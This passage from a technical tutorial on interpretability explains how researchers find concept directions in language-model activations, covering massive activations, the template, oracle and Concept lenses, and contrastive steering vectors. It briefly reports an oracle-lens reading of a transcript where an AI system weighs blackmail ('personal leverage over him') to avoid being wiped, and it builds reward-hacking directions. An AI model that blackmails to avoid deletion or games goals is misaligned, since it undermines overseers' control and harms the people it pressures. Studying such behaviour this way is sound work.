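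| 3 | Skewness, or lopsidedness, along the direction | 1/4,096 | d² ≈ 17 million |
| 4 | Heaviness of the tails, once all variances are equal | 1/262,144 | d³ ≈ 69 billion |

The constants can be large. For the rare concept with a shift of 5, the PCA threshold d/θ² is 1,600 times d.

The number of samples needed jumps to d² at k = 3 for two reasons. At the start, each step makes about 64 times less progress than it would with k = 2. The noise in each sample doesn't shrink with the slope, so the steps also have to be about 64 times smaller for the noise to average out. Together these multiply the number of samples by 64 × 64, which is d.

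Ben Arous and colleagues illustrated this with an unknown direction in 3,000 dimensions. Each sample paired a random input with the value of a known function applied to the input's projection on that direction. They ran the search on 300,000 samples for the function x², which has k = 2, and on 90 million for x³ − 3x, which has k = 3. In both cases the algorithm used almost all of its samples to move away from a starting point nearly perpendicular to the unknown direction. When they started it at a cosine of 0.5 instead, 1.5 million samples were enough for either function. The function x³ alone has k = 1, so a seemingly small change to what one optimises can turn an easy search into a very slow one.

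A score that treats v and −v alike, as variance does, can't have k = 1, because its slope at m = 0 is zero by symmetry. The same applies to a search that measures only how much a steering vector changes the model's output, and not in which way. Even a poor starting direction helps. Starting at m = 0.11 instead of 1/64 makes the slope 7 times larger if k = 2 and about 50 times larger if k = 3. The direction of a related token, or one built from a handful of examples, could provide such a start.

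The theorems cover only algorithms that use each sample once and losses that depend on a single cosine. A loss computed by running a language model depends on much more than that, so the theorems' sample counts do not apply to it. The search probably still has a flat start when the score responds only to the concept.

### Real activations fill the space unevenly

So far we have assumed equal noise in all 4,096 directions, but in real models a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values at certain token positions, often the first. These *massive activations* create attention sinks, which are positions that other tokens attend to when no position is especially relevant. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the activation at such a token keeps nearly the same direction and length across inputs and across later layers. It therefore carries very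 little information about the text.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models and found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in middle-layer activations. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so leaving out one token does not work for every model.

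*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted how many principal components it takes to reach a given share of the variance. Three of its models have exactly 4,096 dimensions:

| Model | Share of variance | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 373 | 240 | 35 |
| | 90% | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 50% | 404 | 310 | 41 |
| | 90% | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
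| Pythia-6.9B | 50% | 391 | 1 | 96 |
| | 90% | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |

The middle layer of Llama looks much less lopsided here than you would expect from the 97% figure, probably because these counts come from words inside sentences and seldom include the first position.

A common summary in a single number is the *participation ratio*. With λ₁, λ₂, … for the variances along the principal components, it is

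PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio measures how evenly variance is spread across a model's d dimensions. It equals d if all directions have the same variance and 1 if one direction has all of it. For example, two directions with variances of 99 and 1 give 1.02. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) reports a ratio of 1.02 in the middle of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, and 19 at its last layer. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reports about 10 in the middle and 70 or more at the output for models of GPT-2's size, which have 768 dimensions.

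The effective dimension depends heavily on how you prepare the activations. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) reports an effective rank, a similar measure, of 1.06 in the middle of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 1,024 dimensions. Rescaling every token's activation to the same length raised it to 309. Anyone quoting an effective dimension should say which tokens went into it and how they were scaled.

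### Variance is a poor guide to what the model uses

Searching only a few dozen high-variance dimensions can miss the feature, because a direction with little variance can still matter a great deal to the model. Quemy compressed the residual stream of six models to fewer dimensions and measured how well the models still predicted text. Every model needed 70–90% of its full width to stay within 5% of its original perplexity.

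In GPT-2 small, two directions account for 90% of the variance in the last layer's activations, and removing the variation along them did practically no harm. Quemy also added vectors of equal length to these activations and measured how much the output probabilities changed, using KL divergence. The divergence averaged 0.56 for random directions. It was only 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance, but 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on the output.

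Other measurements give far fewer important dimensions. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) computed the participation ratio of a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction, and found that it stayed far below the model's width. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) reports that in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the variation closest to the predicted token's direction filled fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts that call for a one-word answer. This count is weaker evidence than it seems because the method limits each of two subspaces to 12 dimensions. Guda also found that the predicted token's direction was nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance, as Quemy did in GPT-2.

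The large and small numbers are compatible because a participation ratio mainly reflects the strongest directions, while near-perfect prediction also needs the weak ones. In GPT-2 small, about a third of tokens could be compressed to 8 dimensions, but 39% needed more than 128, most of them rare. A rare concept may well depend on the same weak directions, although Quemy did not test concepts.

### What remains of the three results

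For guessing, one can replace d by an effective dimension if both the guess and the target come from the same uneven distribution. The typical cosine between two random draws is then about 1/√PR instead of 1/√d. Some values show how much this could help, if the target really lay in the smaller space and all directions in it were equally likely:

| Dimensions | Where the number comes from | Typical random cosine | Chance of reaching 0.5 in one guess |
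|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | Full width | 0.016 | 10⁻²⁵⁸ |
| 2,051 | 90% of variance, middle of Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022 | 10⁻¹³⁰ |
| 240 | 50% of variance, same layer | 0.065 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 19 | Participation ratio, last layer of Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | 1 in 80 |

Guessing therefore remains hopeless even within the 240 directions that hold half the variance. It becomes feasible only in a space of a few dozen dimensions, and the researcher then needs a reason to believe that this space contains the feature direction. If only half of the feature direction's squared length lies in the space, no guess from the space can have a cosine above 0.71 with the feature direction.

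The correction weakens the search for extra variance most. In the spiked model, every background direction has a variance of 1, so any excess that remains as the data grows must come from a concept. In real activations, background variance differs between directions by much more than 2.5%, and more data does not show which part of the variance belongs to the concept. Suppose two perpendicular directions have background variances of 1 and 1.1, and a concept halfway between them adds 0.025. Even with unlimited data, the first principal component is only 7 degrees from the direction with a background variance of 1.1. The guarantee that enough data will reveal any spike therefore no longer holds. A direction with extra variance may also belong to an attention sink or a mixture of concepts.

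One possible fix is *whitening*, which rescales the activations so that all directions have the same variance. But this removes the concept's extra variance along with the background differences, so the search can only use the shape of the distribution. Along v, 1 token in 1,000 lies far out on one side, which doesn't happen along most other directions. A search for this lopsidedness has an information exponent of at least 3, so a gradient search from a random start would need on the order of d² samples instead of d log d.

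For gradient searches, the correction can make the starting point flatter or less flat. It is less flat if the target lies in a small subspace and the search stays there. But if the target lies among the many directions with little variance, a start drawn from typical activations may have a cosine similarity with the target even closer to zero than 1/64.

### High dimension also helps

The geometry that makes a direction hard to guess also limits interference between unrelated directions. Suppose that 50 other concepts are active in a text, each with a strength of 1 along its own random direction. Each one changes the reading along v by about 1/64, with a random sign, so together they change it by about √50/64 ≈ 0.11. The concept itself contributes 1 if it is present. The interference would reach 0.5 with about 1,000 other active concepts. These estimates describe the typical case for random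 directions. The theorem of Garg and colleagues guarantees a correct reading for every combination of active features, so it allows fewer active features.

A large number of dimensions also helps with steering, because adding a vector of length 10 along v changes the reading along an unrelated direction by only about 0.16.

More dimensions also make it easier to recognise a real relationship between two directions. For random directions at d = 4,096, a cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses this random baseline to judge whether steering vectors made for different cues in the prompt are related. For three of the cues in Gemma-3 12B, the cosines between the vectors were 0.49 to 0.82, far beyond chance by this standard.

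Searching for the best match raises the cosine expected by chance. When one direction is compared with all 128,000 tokens of a vocabulary, the best-of-N formula gives an expected best match of about 0.08 from chance alone. For a dictionary of 13 million features, it gives about 0.09. A best match of 0.08 is therefore no evidence that the token and the direction are related, although the same value for a token chosen in advance would be five standard deviations from zero.

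The baseline cosine rises much further when activations are spread unevenly across directions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.75 between the activations of two random text tokens in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that generates text and images. For random directions, the cosine would average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.016. Roughly three quarters of each activation's squared length must therefore come from a component that all the activations share, and subtracting the average activation removes it.

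Subtracting an average is not always enough. Even after this subtraction, the cosines between the concept vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* had a standard deviation of 0.281, compared with the 0.014 expected for random directions in that model. By the 1/√PR rule, the vectors behave as if they came from a space of only about 13 dimensions. If 50 concepts were active along directions like these, their combined interference would be about 2, twice the strength of the concept being read. Unlike a plain projection, a trained probe can correct for part of this interference, as the vector (1, −0.75) does in the cat example.

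A comparison should therefore use random directions that resemble the real ones. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares a steering vector with random directions from the whole space and with random directions from the space spanned by the eight leading principal components. Two random directions in an eight-dimensional space typically have a cosine with an absolute value of 0.35, so a cosine that looks very large compared with 1/64 may be ordinary there. Oskin warns that angles near 90 degrees are easy to over-interpret in high dimensions, because almost all pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular.

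Small overlaps between features do not seem to be the main obstacle to recovering a direction. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) built artificial activations from one feature with a known direction and a random selection of others, limiting how much any two features could overlap. They computed the difference-in-means direction and measured how far apart the two groups of activations were compared with the spread inside each group. This ratio closely tracked how well the computed direction matched the true one (rank correlation 0.91). It was only weakly related to the number of other active features (−0.33) and not at all to the largest overlap between features (−0.01). Bhattarai and Alhanai warn instead that other features may regularly occur with the concept in the texts used. Extra dimensions do not help with this, because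 the average then contains both features even if their directions are perpendicular.

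## Building a direction for a name of several tokens

Even a poor starting direction makes a search much easier, and a concept like "black hole" seems to come with two, the directions for *black* and *hole*. The tokenizer is worth checking before trying to combine such pieces. "Blackmail" has no token of its own in the Claude models discussed above, but it has one in Qwen3.6-27B, as ec75hash (2026) notes in *Template lens*, a small public project. If the name does take several tokens, three published methods can build a direction for all of it. Their computing time ranges from a few minutes to thousands of hours.

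### Why adding the tokens' directions fails

Adding the token vectors gives the same result for "black hole" and "hole black". *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where both orders are real words. Gemma 2 splits "admit" into *ad* and *mit*, and the same tokens in reverse order spell "mitad", Spanish for "half".

A sum also responds to every other name that shares one of the tokens. If the directions for *black*, *hole* and *coffee* are perpendicular and equally long, the sums for "black hole" and "black coffee" have a cosine of 0.5. To measure how much averaging loses, Gong and colleagues took 500 words that have their own token, split each one in two ("airport" into *air* and *port*), and averaged the J-lens directions of the pieces. The average was closer to the whole word's direction than to those of the other 499 words in only 23–67%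 of cases, depending on the model.

Valois and colleagues kept the order by representing a word as a *frame*, the ordered list of its tokens' unembedding rows. For a word with rows a₁, a₂, … and another with rows b₁, b₂, …, they define

similarity = (a₁ᵀMb₁ + a₂ᵀMb₂ + …) / √(mn),

where m and n are the numbers of tokens, M corrects for the uneven spread of the rows, and the sum stops at the end of the shorter word. With perpendicular rows of length 1 and no correction, "admit" scores 1 with itself and 0 with "mitad". But "black hole" still scores 0.5 with "black coffee". It scores 0 with "hole", because the formula compares *hole* with *black*.

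As support, Valois and colleagues report that over 99% of the words in a large multilingual dictionary have linearly independent token vectors. This is weak evidence, because a handful of vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always linearly independent. A frame also has one column per token, while the residual stream has a single vector at each position, so a frame doesn't provide a direction to read or add.

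Models themselves combine a word's tokens into one vector. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that after three to five layers, the activation at a word's last token usually decodes as the whole word, although this never happens for 23% of multi-token words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that in twelve models, attention brings in a signal from the earlier tokens and the MLP combines it with the last token's embedding. Its experiments used only single-token words that the researchers had split artificially, so rare words and names may work differently.

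The combined vector depends on the order of the tokens. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), reversing a word's pieces produced a vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with the original. The paper also compared the vectors with human ratings of how related two words are. For pairs of multi-token words, rows of the embedding table hardly predicted the ratings (rank correlations of 0.15 and 0.06 in two models). Activations from around layer 5 predicted them much better (0.59 and 0.51), nearly as well as the table does for single-token words.

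However, the vector at a word's last token mainly reflects that the model has just read the word. Detecting blackmail in a text that never uses the word requires a direction that tracks whether the model is representing the concept.

### The template lens

The *template lens*, from an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, builds a direction for a word of several tokens from texts that lead up to that word. The procedure for "photosynthesis" is as follows.

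1. Claude writes short passages on varied topics and in varied styles, each of which has "photosynthesis" as its natural next word. The passages stop just before the word and never contain it.
2. The model under study reads the passages. The experimenters average its activations at the last position, which gives μ_w.
3. They subtract μ, the average over the passages for all the words on their list.
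4. They multiply the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, after adding a small constant λ to its diagonal to keep the inverse stable.

The result is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ).

The last step gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot anyway. Suppose the passages for "photosynthesis" shift the activation by (2, 1), and activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Then t_w is about (0.02, 1). The shift is about one standard deviation of the activations when measured along t_w, but only a quarter of one when measured along (2, 1).

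The template is therefore a vector for reading. The plain difference μ_w − μ is closer to what the model writes when it is about to output "photosynthesis", and is the better estimate of the feature direction as defined here. The experimenters nevertheless use t_w for both reading and writing. Anyone who has only the templates and the covariance matrix can recover the difference by multiplying t_w by Σ + λI.

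A result called *Stein's lemma* links the template to the J-lens. For a Gaussian variable x with mean μ and covariance Σ, and a smooth function g,

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)].

In one dimension, this is integration by parts. Let x be the activation and g(x) the probability that the next word is w. The left side is then how much a small change in the activation changes that probability on average, which is nearly what the J-lens computes for a single token. On the right side, g(x) weights each activation by how likely w is to follow it, so E[g(x)(x − μ)] equals the overall probability of w times (μ_w − μ). The right side is therefore the template, apart from λ and a constant factor.

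Real activations are not Gaussian, and the next word also depends on activations at other positions, so the lemma makes the link plausible but does not prove it. ec75hash built templates for 12 words in Qwen3.6-27B. The templates for single-token words had a median cosine of 0.115 with the J-lens directions for the same words, which is about eight standard deviations above chance in 5,120 dimensions but far from a match. The small number of passages could explain part of the gap, because all the templates came from 624 passages and so lie in a space of at most 623 dimensions. If a J-lens direction is spread evenly over all 5,120 dimensions, no vector in that space can have a cosine above 0.35 with it.

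### How well templates work

When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven template, the model's answer about the composer of *Swan Lake* changed to "German". Swapping *tch* for *beeth* had not produced that answer. The reverse template swap worked on a prompt about Beethoven. On the 126 questions where the J-lens had done worse as names got longer, the template lens found the unstated answer about equally often at every length. Its success rate on 112 swaps was also about the same at every length. For single tokens, it was roughly as good as the J-lens.

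ec75hash found a similar pattern on passages that the templates had not been built from:

| Tokens in the name | Template lens ranks the right word first of 12 | J-lens has the first token in its top 10 of 248,320 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 92% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% |
| 4 | 92% | 0% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, since guessing would get 8% in the first. The bottom row covers only two names, "Tchaikovsky" and "eavesdropping", with 12 passages each. In a harder test with 175 words, many of them near-synonyms for deception, the right word came first 31% of the time and was in the top ten 52% of the time.

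Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues list several faults in the template lens. In early layers, it sometimes shows the final answer when the model should still be working on an intermediate step. This is probably because a template picks up anything that predicts the word, including clues the model has not yet used to work it out. A few words also rank high on many transcripts where they are irrelevant, and the experimenters removed them from the list. Even at the last layer, the word the model produced next was among the top ten only 67% of the time.

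The passages can be at fault too. ec75hash found that for 13 of the 175 words, including "scheming" and "infiltrate", the intended word was rarely among the model's 50 most likely continuations. The writer of a passage may expect a word that the model under study doesn't, so it makes sense to check the model's predictions. Words with two meanings cause another problem. For example, the template for "bluff" responded to "cliff".

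Finally, one has to choose the vocabulary in advance. Each word takes a few hundred forward passes, so the original list of about 12,700 common words took millions. For Qwen3.6-27B, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides ready-made templates at all 64 layers for 13,174 words and phrases, including "ice cream" and "what this means".

### The oracle lens

Nobody can list every possible phrase in advance. The *oracle lens*, from the same appendix, trains two additional models to get around this. The first, the *reconstructor*, learns from existing templates to turn any phrase into a template vector. The experimenters then freeze it and train the second, the *oracle*, to look at an activation and propose phrases. With t₁, t₂, … for the vectors that the reconstructor returns for the phrases, they fit

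activation ≈ c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c_K t_K, with every c ≥ 0,

and reward the oracle for how much of the activation the sum accounts for.

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance of the whitened activations. Some of this could be chance, since the ten best of a billion random directions would together explain about 10% of a random vector in 4,096 dimensions, by the best-of-N formula. The fit is therefore probably real, but it leaves more than two thirds of the variance unexplained. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the method recovers only what the model could put into words.

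The phrases can be much more informative than single tokens. In the transcript about blackmail, where the J-lens had shown *black*, the oracle lens produced "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him" at an ordinary word in an email's sign-off. It also produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at the timestamp of an email announcing that the AI system would be wiped. That phrase was evidently not a prediction of the next words, because when the experimenters let the model continue from that point, it wrote only things like "2 hours ago".

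Because the reconstructor is frozen and the fit is a plain sum, the experimenters suspect that the oracle is less likely to produce made-up details than free-text activation readers, whose two halves are trained together. They have not shown this directly.

*Oracle Lens*, by agu18dec, includes a public version for Qwen3.6-27B. With eight phrases, its variants explained 15–19% of the whitened variance on new activations, compared with 48% for the kind of phrase lists they were trained to imitate. Doubling the training examples from 100,000 to 200,000 made no difference.

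### Concept Lens

Gong and colleagues wanted to avoid both the fixed list and the extra training. Their method, *Concept Lens*, uses the model under study to generate candidates and then to produce a vector for each.

The method finds candidate names by taking possible first tokens from the top 100 of the J-lens list. The model extends each token into a name by completing a sentence about what concept it would think of while reading the text. For example, *Black* may become "black hole" or "black coffee". At most 25 candidates remain at each layer.

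To get a vector for a candidate C, the method puts it into a fixed prompt, which asks the model to remember the concept and then goes on with "The capital of France is Paris." The activations come from this last sentence. Since the sentence is the same for every candidate, differences between the activations must come from the concept that precedes it. With h_t(C) for the activation at position t of the sentence and μ_t for its average over other concepts,

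v_C = α₁(h₁(C) − μ₁) + α₂(h₂(C) − μ₂) + …

Gong and colleagues set the weights α using 300 single-token words, giving a position more weight if its activations agree better with those words' J-lens directions. The resulting vector belongs to one layer. To use it at another layer, they look for a vector there that has nearly the same effect on the final layer, according to the J-lens. A candidate's score is the cosine between its effect on the final layer and the effect of the activation under study. Single tokens get the same kind of score, so words and phrases can be ranked together.

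The main test used 2,400 prompts on each of five models. One prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model has to think of a black hole in order to answer "event horizon". A method succeeded if it ranked the intermediate concept in the top ten at any layer in a broad middle band. Gong and colleagues also ran Concept Lens with the *R-lens*, a variant of the J-lens that simplifies how derivatives pass through some of the model's nonlinear steps and gives cleaner results in early layers. The averages over the five models were:

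| Method | Concept among the candidates | Concept in the top ten | Top ten when the experimenters supply the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template lens with 38,400 concepts | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

When the concept was supplied, the J-lens version scored between 80% and 99% on individual models. The bottleneck is therefore proposing the right candidate. All three methods put the concept in the top ten about 84–88% of the time when it was available, so Concept Lens's large lead in the middle column comes almost entirely from better candidates. The last column doesn't compare the vectors fairly, because the right concept had at most 25 rivals in Concept Lens and over 38,000 in the template lens.

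When models fail to propose the right concept, the problem usually seems to be its first token. Given the correct first token and the prompt, the models completed the name correctly in 89.9% of cases. When they proposed concepts from the prompt alone, they found the right one 54% of the time on average. On Qwen3.6-27B, using the prompt alone worked better than starting from R-lens tokens (62% against 43%), so combining candidates from both sources would probably find more of the right concepts.

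None of this matters to someone who already knows the name, because they can put "black hole" directly into the fixed prompt. They only need the resulting vector to be good.

### Is it the right vector?

In the split-word test, the method built a vector from the pieces of a word, such as *air* and *port* for "airport". In 98.0–99.8% of cases, this vector was closer to the word's own direction than to any of the other 499. This is encouraging, but in thousands of dimensions a vector can be closest to one of 500 directions without being close to it. In a related check with the R-lens on three models, the median cosine between the derived vector and the token's own direction was only 0.34 to 0.45.

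Telling apart names that share their first token is harder. Gong and colleagues tested 37 pairs of prompts whose hidden concepts began with the same token. A pair counted as correct only if each prompt's activation scored higher for its own concept than for the other prompt's. The method got 19 to 26 pairs right, depending on the model, compared with about nine expected from guessing. Averaging the token directions got 7 to 18 right in the three smaller models.

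The scores depend on the activation, not just on which candidates sound plausible. With the candidates held fixed, the right concept ranked in the top ten in 61–88% of cases, but in only 1–11% when the experimenters substituted the activation from a different prompt. The two prompts described different things, so a vector for the general topic might also have passed this test.

In a more demanding, causal test, Gong and colleagues removed the component along one concept's vector, added another concept's vector, and checked whether the answer changed to match. With the J-lens version, the new answer entered the top ten and the old one dropped out in 16% of trials on Qwen3.6-27B, the lowest rate, and 59% on Llama-3.3-70B, the highest. Adding a random direction of the same strength did this in less than 2% of trials.

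Templates did poorly in this test, at 1–10%, which seems to conflict with the successful swaps by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues. The two groups used different models and different rules for the swap, which may explain the gap. The strength of the swap may also have contributed. Gong and colleagues set it by measuring how far a normal activation extends along the vector. Templates favour directions along which activations vary little, so the added vector may have been too short to have much effect. Using μ_w − μ instead doesn't reliably fix the problem. When ec75hash added the difference between the two composers' averages, Tchaikovsky's birthplace changed from Russia to Germany at two settings, but the reverse swap failed, and a control swap of "fire" for "mirror" disrupted the text.

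### Choosing among the three

Gong and colleagues compared how many hours the methods take for Qwen3.6-27B on an A100, a common data-centre chip. The figures exclude the time needed to compute the J-lens, which the first and third methods both require.

| Method | Preparation | Which names | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template lens | 20–30 hours and $1,500–2,000 for 38,400 concepts | Those on the list | Possible, with conflicting results |
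| Oracle lens | About 2,000–4,000 hours for one layer | Any phrase | Possible in principle, since each phrase has a vector |
| Concept Lens | At most 0.1 hours for 52 layers | Any name one supplies or the model proposes | Worked in 16–59% of trials |

The only direct comparison between Concept Lens and an oracle lens provides little evidence about which reads better, because it used a single layer of Qwen3.6-27B, just before the layers where concepts become easy to read, and both methods found the concept in less than 3% of cases.

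For a single known name, Concept Lens is a good place to start, because it needs only one more forward pass after calibration. A template is a good second check. At the rates above, its passages cost about five cents, and fitting even the 175-word set took only 13 minutes on one graphics card. The two vectors come from different sources, one from the model's processing of the name and the other from contexts that call for it, so agreement between them is useful evidence. The vectors to compare are v_C and μ_w − μ at the same layer, because the template t_w is a reading vector and could point elsewhere even if both methods had found the same concept. A swap on a prompt that requires the concept without naming it can then test whether the model uses the direction.

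If the concept probably has a name but the name is unknown, Concept Lens can generate candidates, although it will miss many. The template lens is suited to scanning a lot of text for a fixed list of concepts, since it takes about half a second per prompt, compared with more than four seconds for Concept Lens. Training an oracle lens makes sense only for a group that will study one model at length and wants to find phrases that nobody thought to list.

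## Building a direction from contrasting texts

The concept "appearing to meet a goal without meeting it" has no settled name that a researcher could put into a prompt or use as the natural next word of a passage. But anyone who can describe the concept can write texts that express it, or have a language model write hundreds. Computing a difference-in-means direction from these texts and a contrasting set is easy, but finding texts that differ only in the concept is hard.

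### The procedure

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of such texts called Feature Stories. Its concepts include reward hacking, which is close to the description above.

1. Choose an opposite. For reward hacking, it is "genuine goal pursuit".
2. Describe the difference in a sentence or two. Here it is "whether one actually solves the problem or just appears to".
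3. Have a language model invent a situation and write two stories from it, one for each side, or *pole*, while keeping the characters, language and genre the same.
4. Run the model under study on the stories, record the residual stream at one layer, and average it over the tokens of each story.
5. Average over all the stories for each pole and subtract.

With μ₊ and μ₋ for the two averages, the result is

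v = μ₊ − μ₋.

The subtraction works because activations are approximately sums of features. If both stories are English diary entries about a programmer, their activations are roughly "English + diary + programmer + reward hacking" and "English + diary + programmer + genuine effort". Subtracting the second from the first cancels the shared features and leaves "reward hacking − genuine effort".

### The opposite is part of the definition

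Subtracting a contrasting text also subtracts that text's own features, so the resulting direction depends on which text is chosen. Suppose a model represents pretence along a direction p and success along a perpendicular direction s of equal length. A story about a faked success contains pretence but no success. Subtracting a story about a genuine success gives p − s, while subtracting a story about an openly admitted failure gives p alone. The cosine between the two is only 0.71. Honest failures also score higher than honest successes along p − s, although neither involves pretence.

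Scherbakov and colleagues define a direction by a pair of opposite concepts rather than by a single concept. Their example is calm. If one subtracted the average over many other emotions instead of a named opposite, the result would largely point from unpleasant to pleasant, because most of the emotions on such a list are unpleasant. It would also change whenever someone edited the list.

Naming an opposite does not remove this problem if one pole is good and the other bad. Across the 1,036 vectors in the study, a single shared direction accounted for 23–25% of the total squared length in each of three models, and it ran roughly from good to bad. Pairs such as earning trust versus breaking trust were at one end. As a check, the experimenters subtracted the average activation on one-star product reviews from the average on five-star reviews, and the result had a cosine of about 0.3 with the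 mean of all the concept vectors. Someone who wants a direction for the pretence in reward hacking, and not for its badness, should therefore choose an equally bad opposite, such as admitted failure.

The way the texts are presented also affects the direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat using seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions, yet they steered about equally well on average. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* similarly reports a vector that had an effect on another dataset without being aligned with that dataset's own vector. Successful steering therefore does not show that a contrast has isolated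 the intended concept.

### From one pair of prompts to two million stories

According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), an early version called Activation Addition took the difference in activations between one pair of prompts. Contrastive Activation Addition averaged the differences over many pairs. In the version that Braun used, both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, for example whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and differ only in the letter of the answer. The two texts are therefore nearly identical, but the method requires a concept that someone can turn into such questions.

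Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) used texts written by the model under study to find *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits. *Neural Transparency* (2025) applied the method to Llama-3.2-3B. A second model wrote five pairs of instructions, one telling Llama to show the trait and the other to show its opposite. Llama answered a set of questions under each instruction, giving 400 responses. The experimenters kept activations only from responses rated as following the instruction, averaged them over tokens, and took the difference between the two sets. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the method to 240 traits, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applied it to 53. The method captures the model's own behavior rather than how it reads fiction. Its weakness is that the instruction is still in the context while the model answers, so the vector may partly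 represent having received that instruction.

Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues used stories instead in a 2026 study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026) repeated the study on Gemma-2-27B in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, which describes the method in detail. Claude wrote 12 new stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in total, without naming the emotion. Each emotion's vector was the average activation on its stories minus the average over all emotions. Hollowell read 300 of the stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the right emotion. The main direction of variation among the Gemma vectors correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original study, so the method evidently gives similar results in very different models.

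Scherbakov and colleagues also used stories, but paired every concept with its own opposite. They defined 1,036 pairs, mostly related to AI safety, in 148 classes such as honesty and deception, compassion and cruelty, and planning styles. A language model helped draft the description of each pair, a person finalised it, and the rest was automatic. For every pair, two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote stories of 200 to 400 words in five languages (English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German) and ten genres, from diaries and fables to memos and news reports. Each combination of model, language and genre covered ten situations, giving 1,000 stories for each pole of a pair and 2,072,000 overall. The cost was about $500, or $0.48 a pair.

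The experimenters extracted vectors from six models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. To see whether these depended on the particular kind of story, they built each vector without one language, genre or generator and used it to classify the omitted stories. They also compared it with a vector built only from the omitted stories. The medians for three models were:

| Omitted group | AUROC on the omitted stories | Cosine with the omitted group's own vector |
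|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.947–0.959 |
| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.914–0.920 |
| One generator | 0.993–0.998 | 0.865–0.873 |

The vectors transferred almost perfectly as classifiers, but changing the writer still changed their direction considerably, since a cosine of 0.87 is an angle of about 30 degrees. All of these tests used synthetic stories. The study tested real text and steering separately.

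### What else gets into the difference

The subtraction keeps everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, whether or not it belongs to the concept.

Length is the simplest example of an unintended difference between the two sets of texts. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared activations on mathematics problems, which require reasoning, with activations on short factual questions, which require memory. Token count alone predicted very well which set a prompt came from. Pairing prompts of nearly equal length left only 20 usable examples. It is much easier to specify the length when generating the texts, as Feature Stories does.

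Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much an unbalanced topic can damage a steering vector. For ten concepts, they built one training set with a natural mixture of topics and another with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed the vector as a class average minus the average of all classes. In the unbalanced set, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction, and its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic's component raised the score to 0.583, so the topic was clearly the cause of the drop.

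That repair requires knowing the topic. Xenos and colleagues therefore also developed a method that uses texts for several other concepts instead of topic labels. It keeps only the part of the vector along directions in which activations vary more for the target concept than for the others. With the same unbalanced topics, its score fell by only 12%. The emotion study used a cruder version. It took the main directions of variation on emotionally neutral dialogues, enough to explain half the variance in those dialogues, and removed them from every vector. In Hollowell's replication, this removed 18% of the vectors' variance. Both corrections can also remove part of the concept if its direction overlaps with the directions they remove.

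Wording is much harder to control than length or topic. The word "sorry" appeared in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. Scherbakov and colleagues found that a classifier using only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases could tell the poles apart with a median AUROC of 0.986. In *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) for detecting and steering 500 concepts, counting words detected the concepts almost as well as difference-in-means on activations, with an AUROC of 0.914 compared with 0.942.

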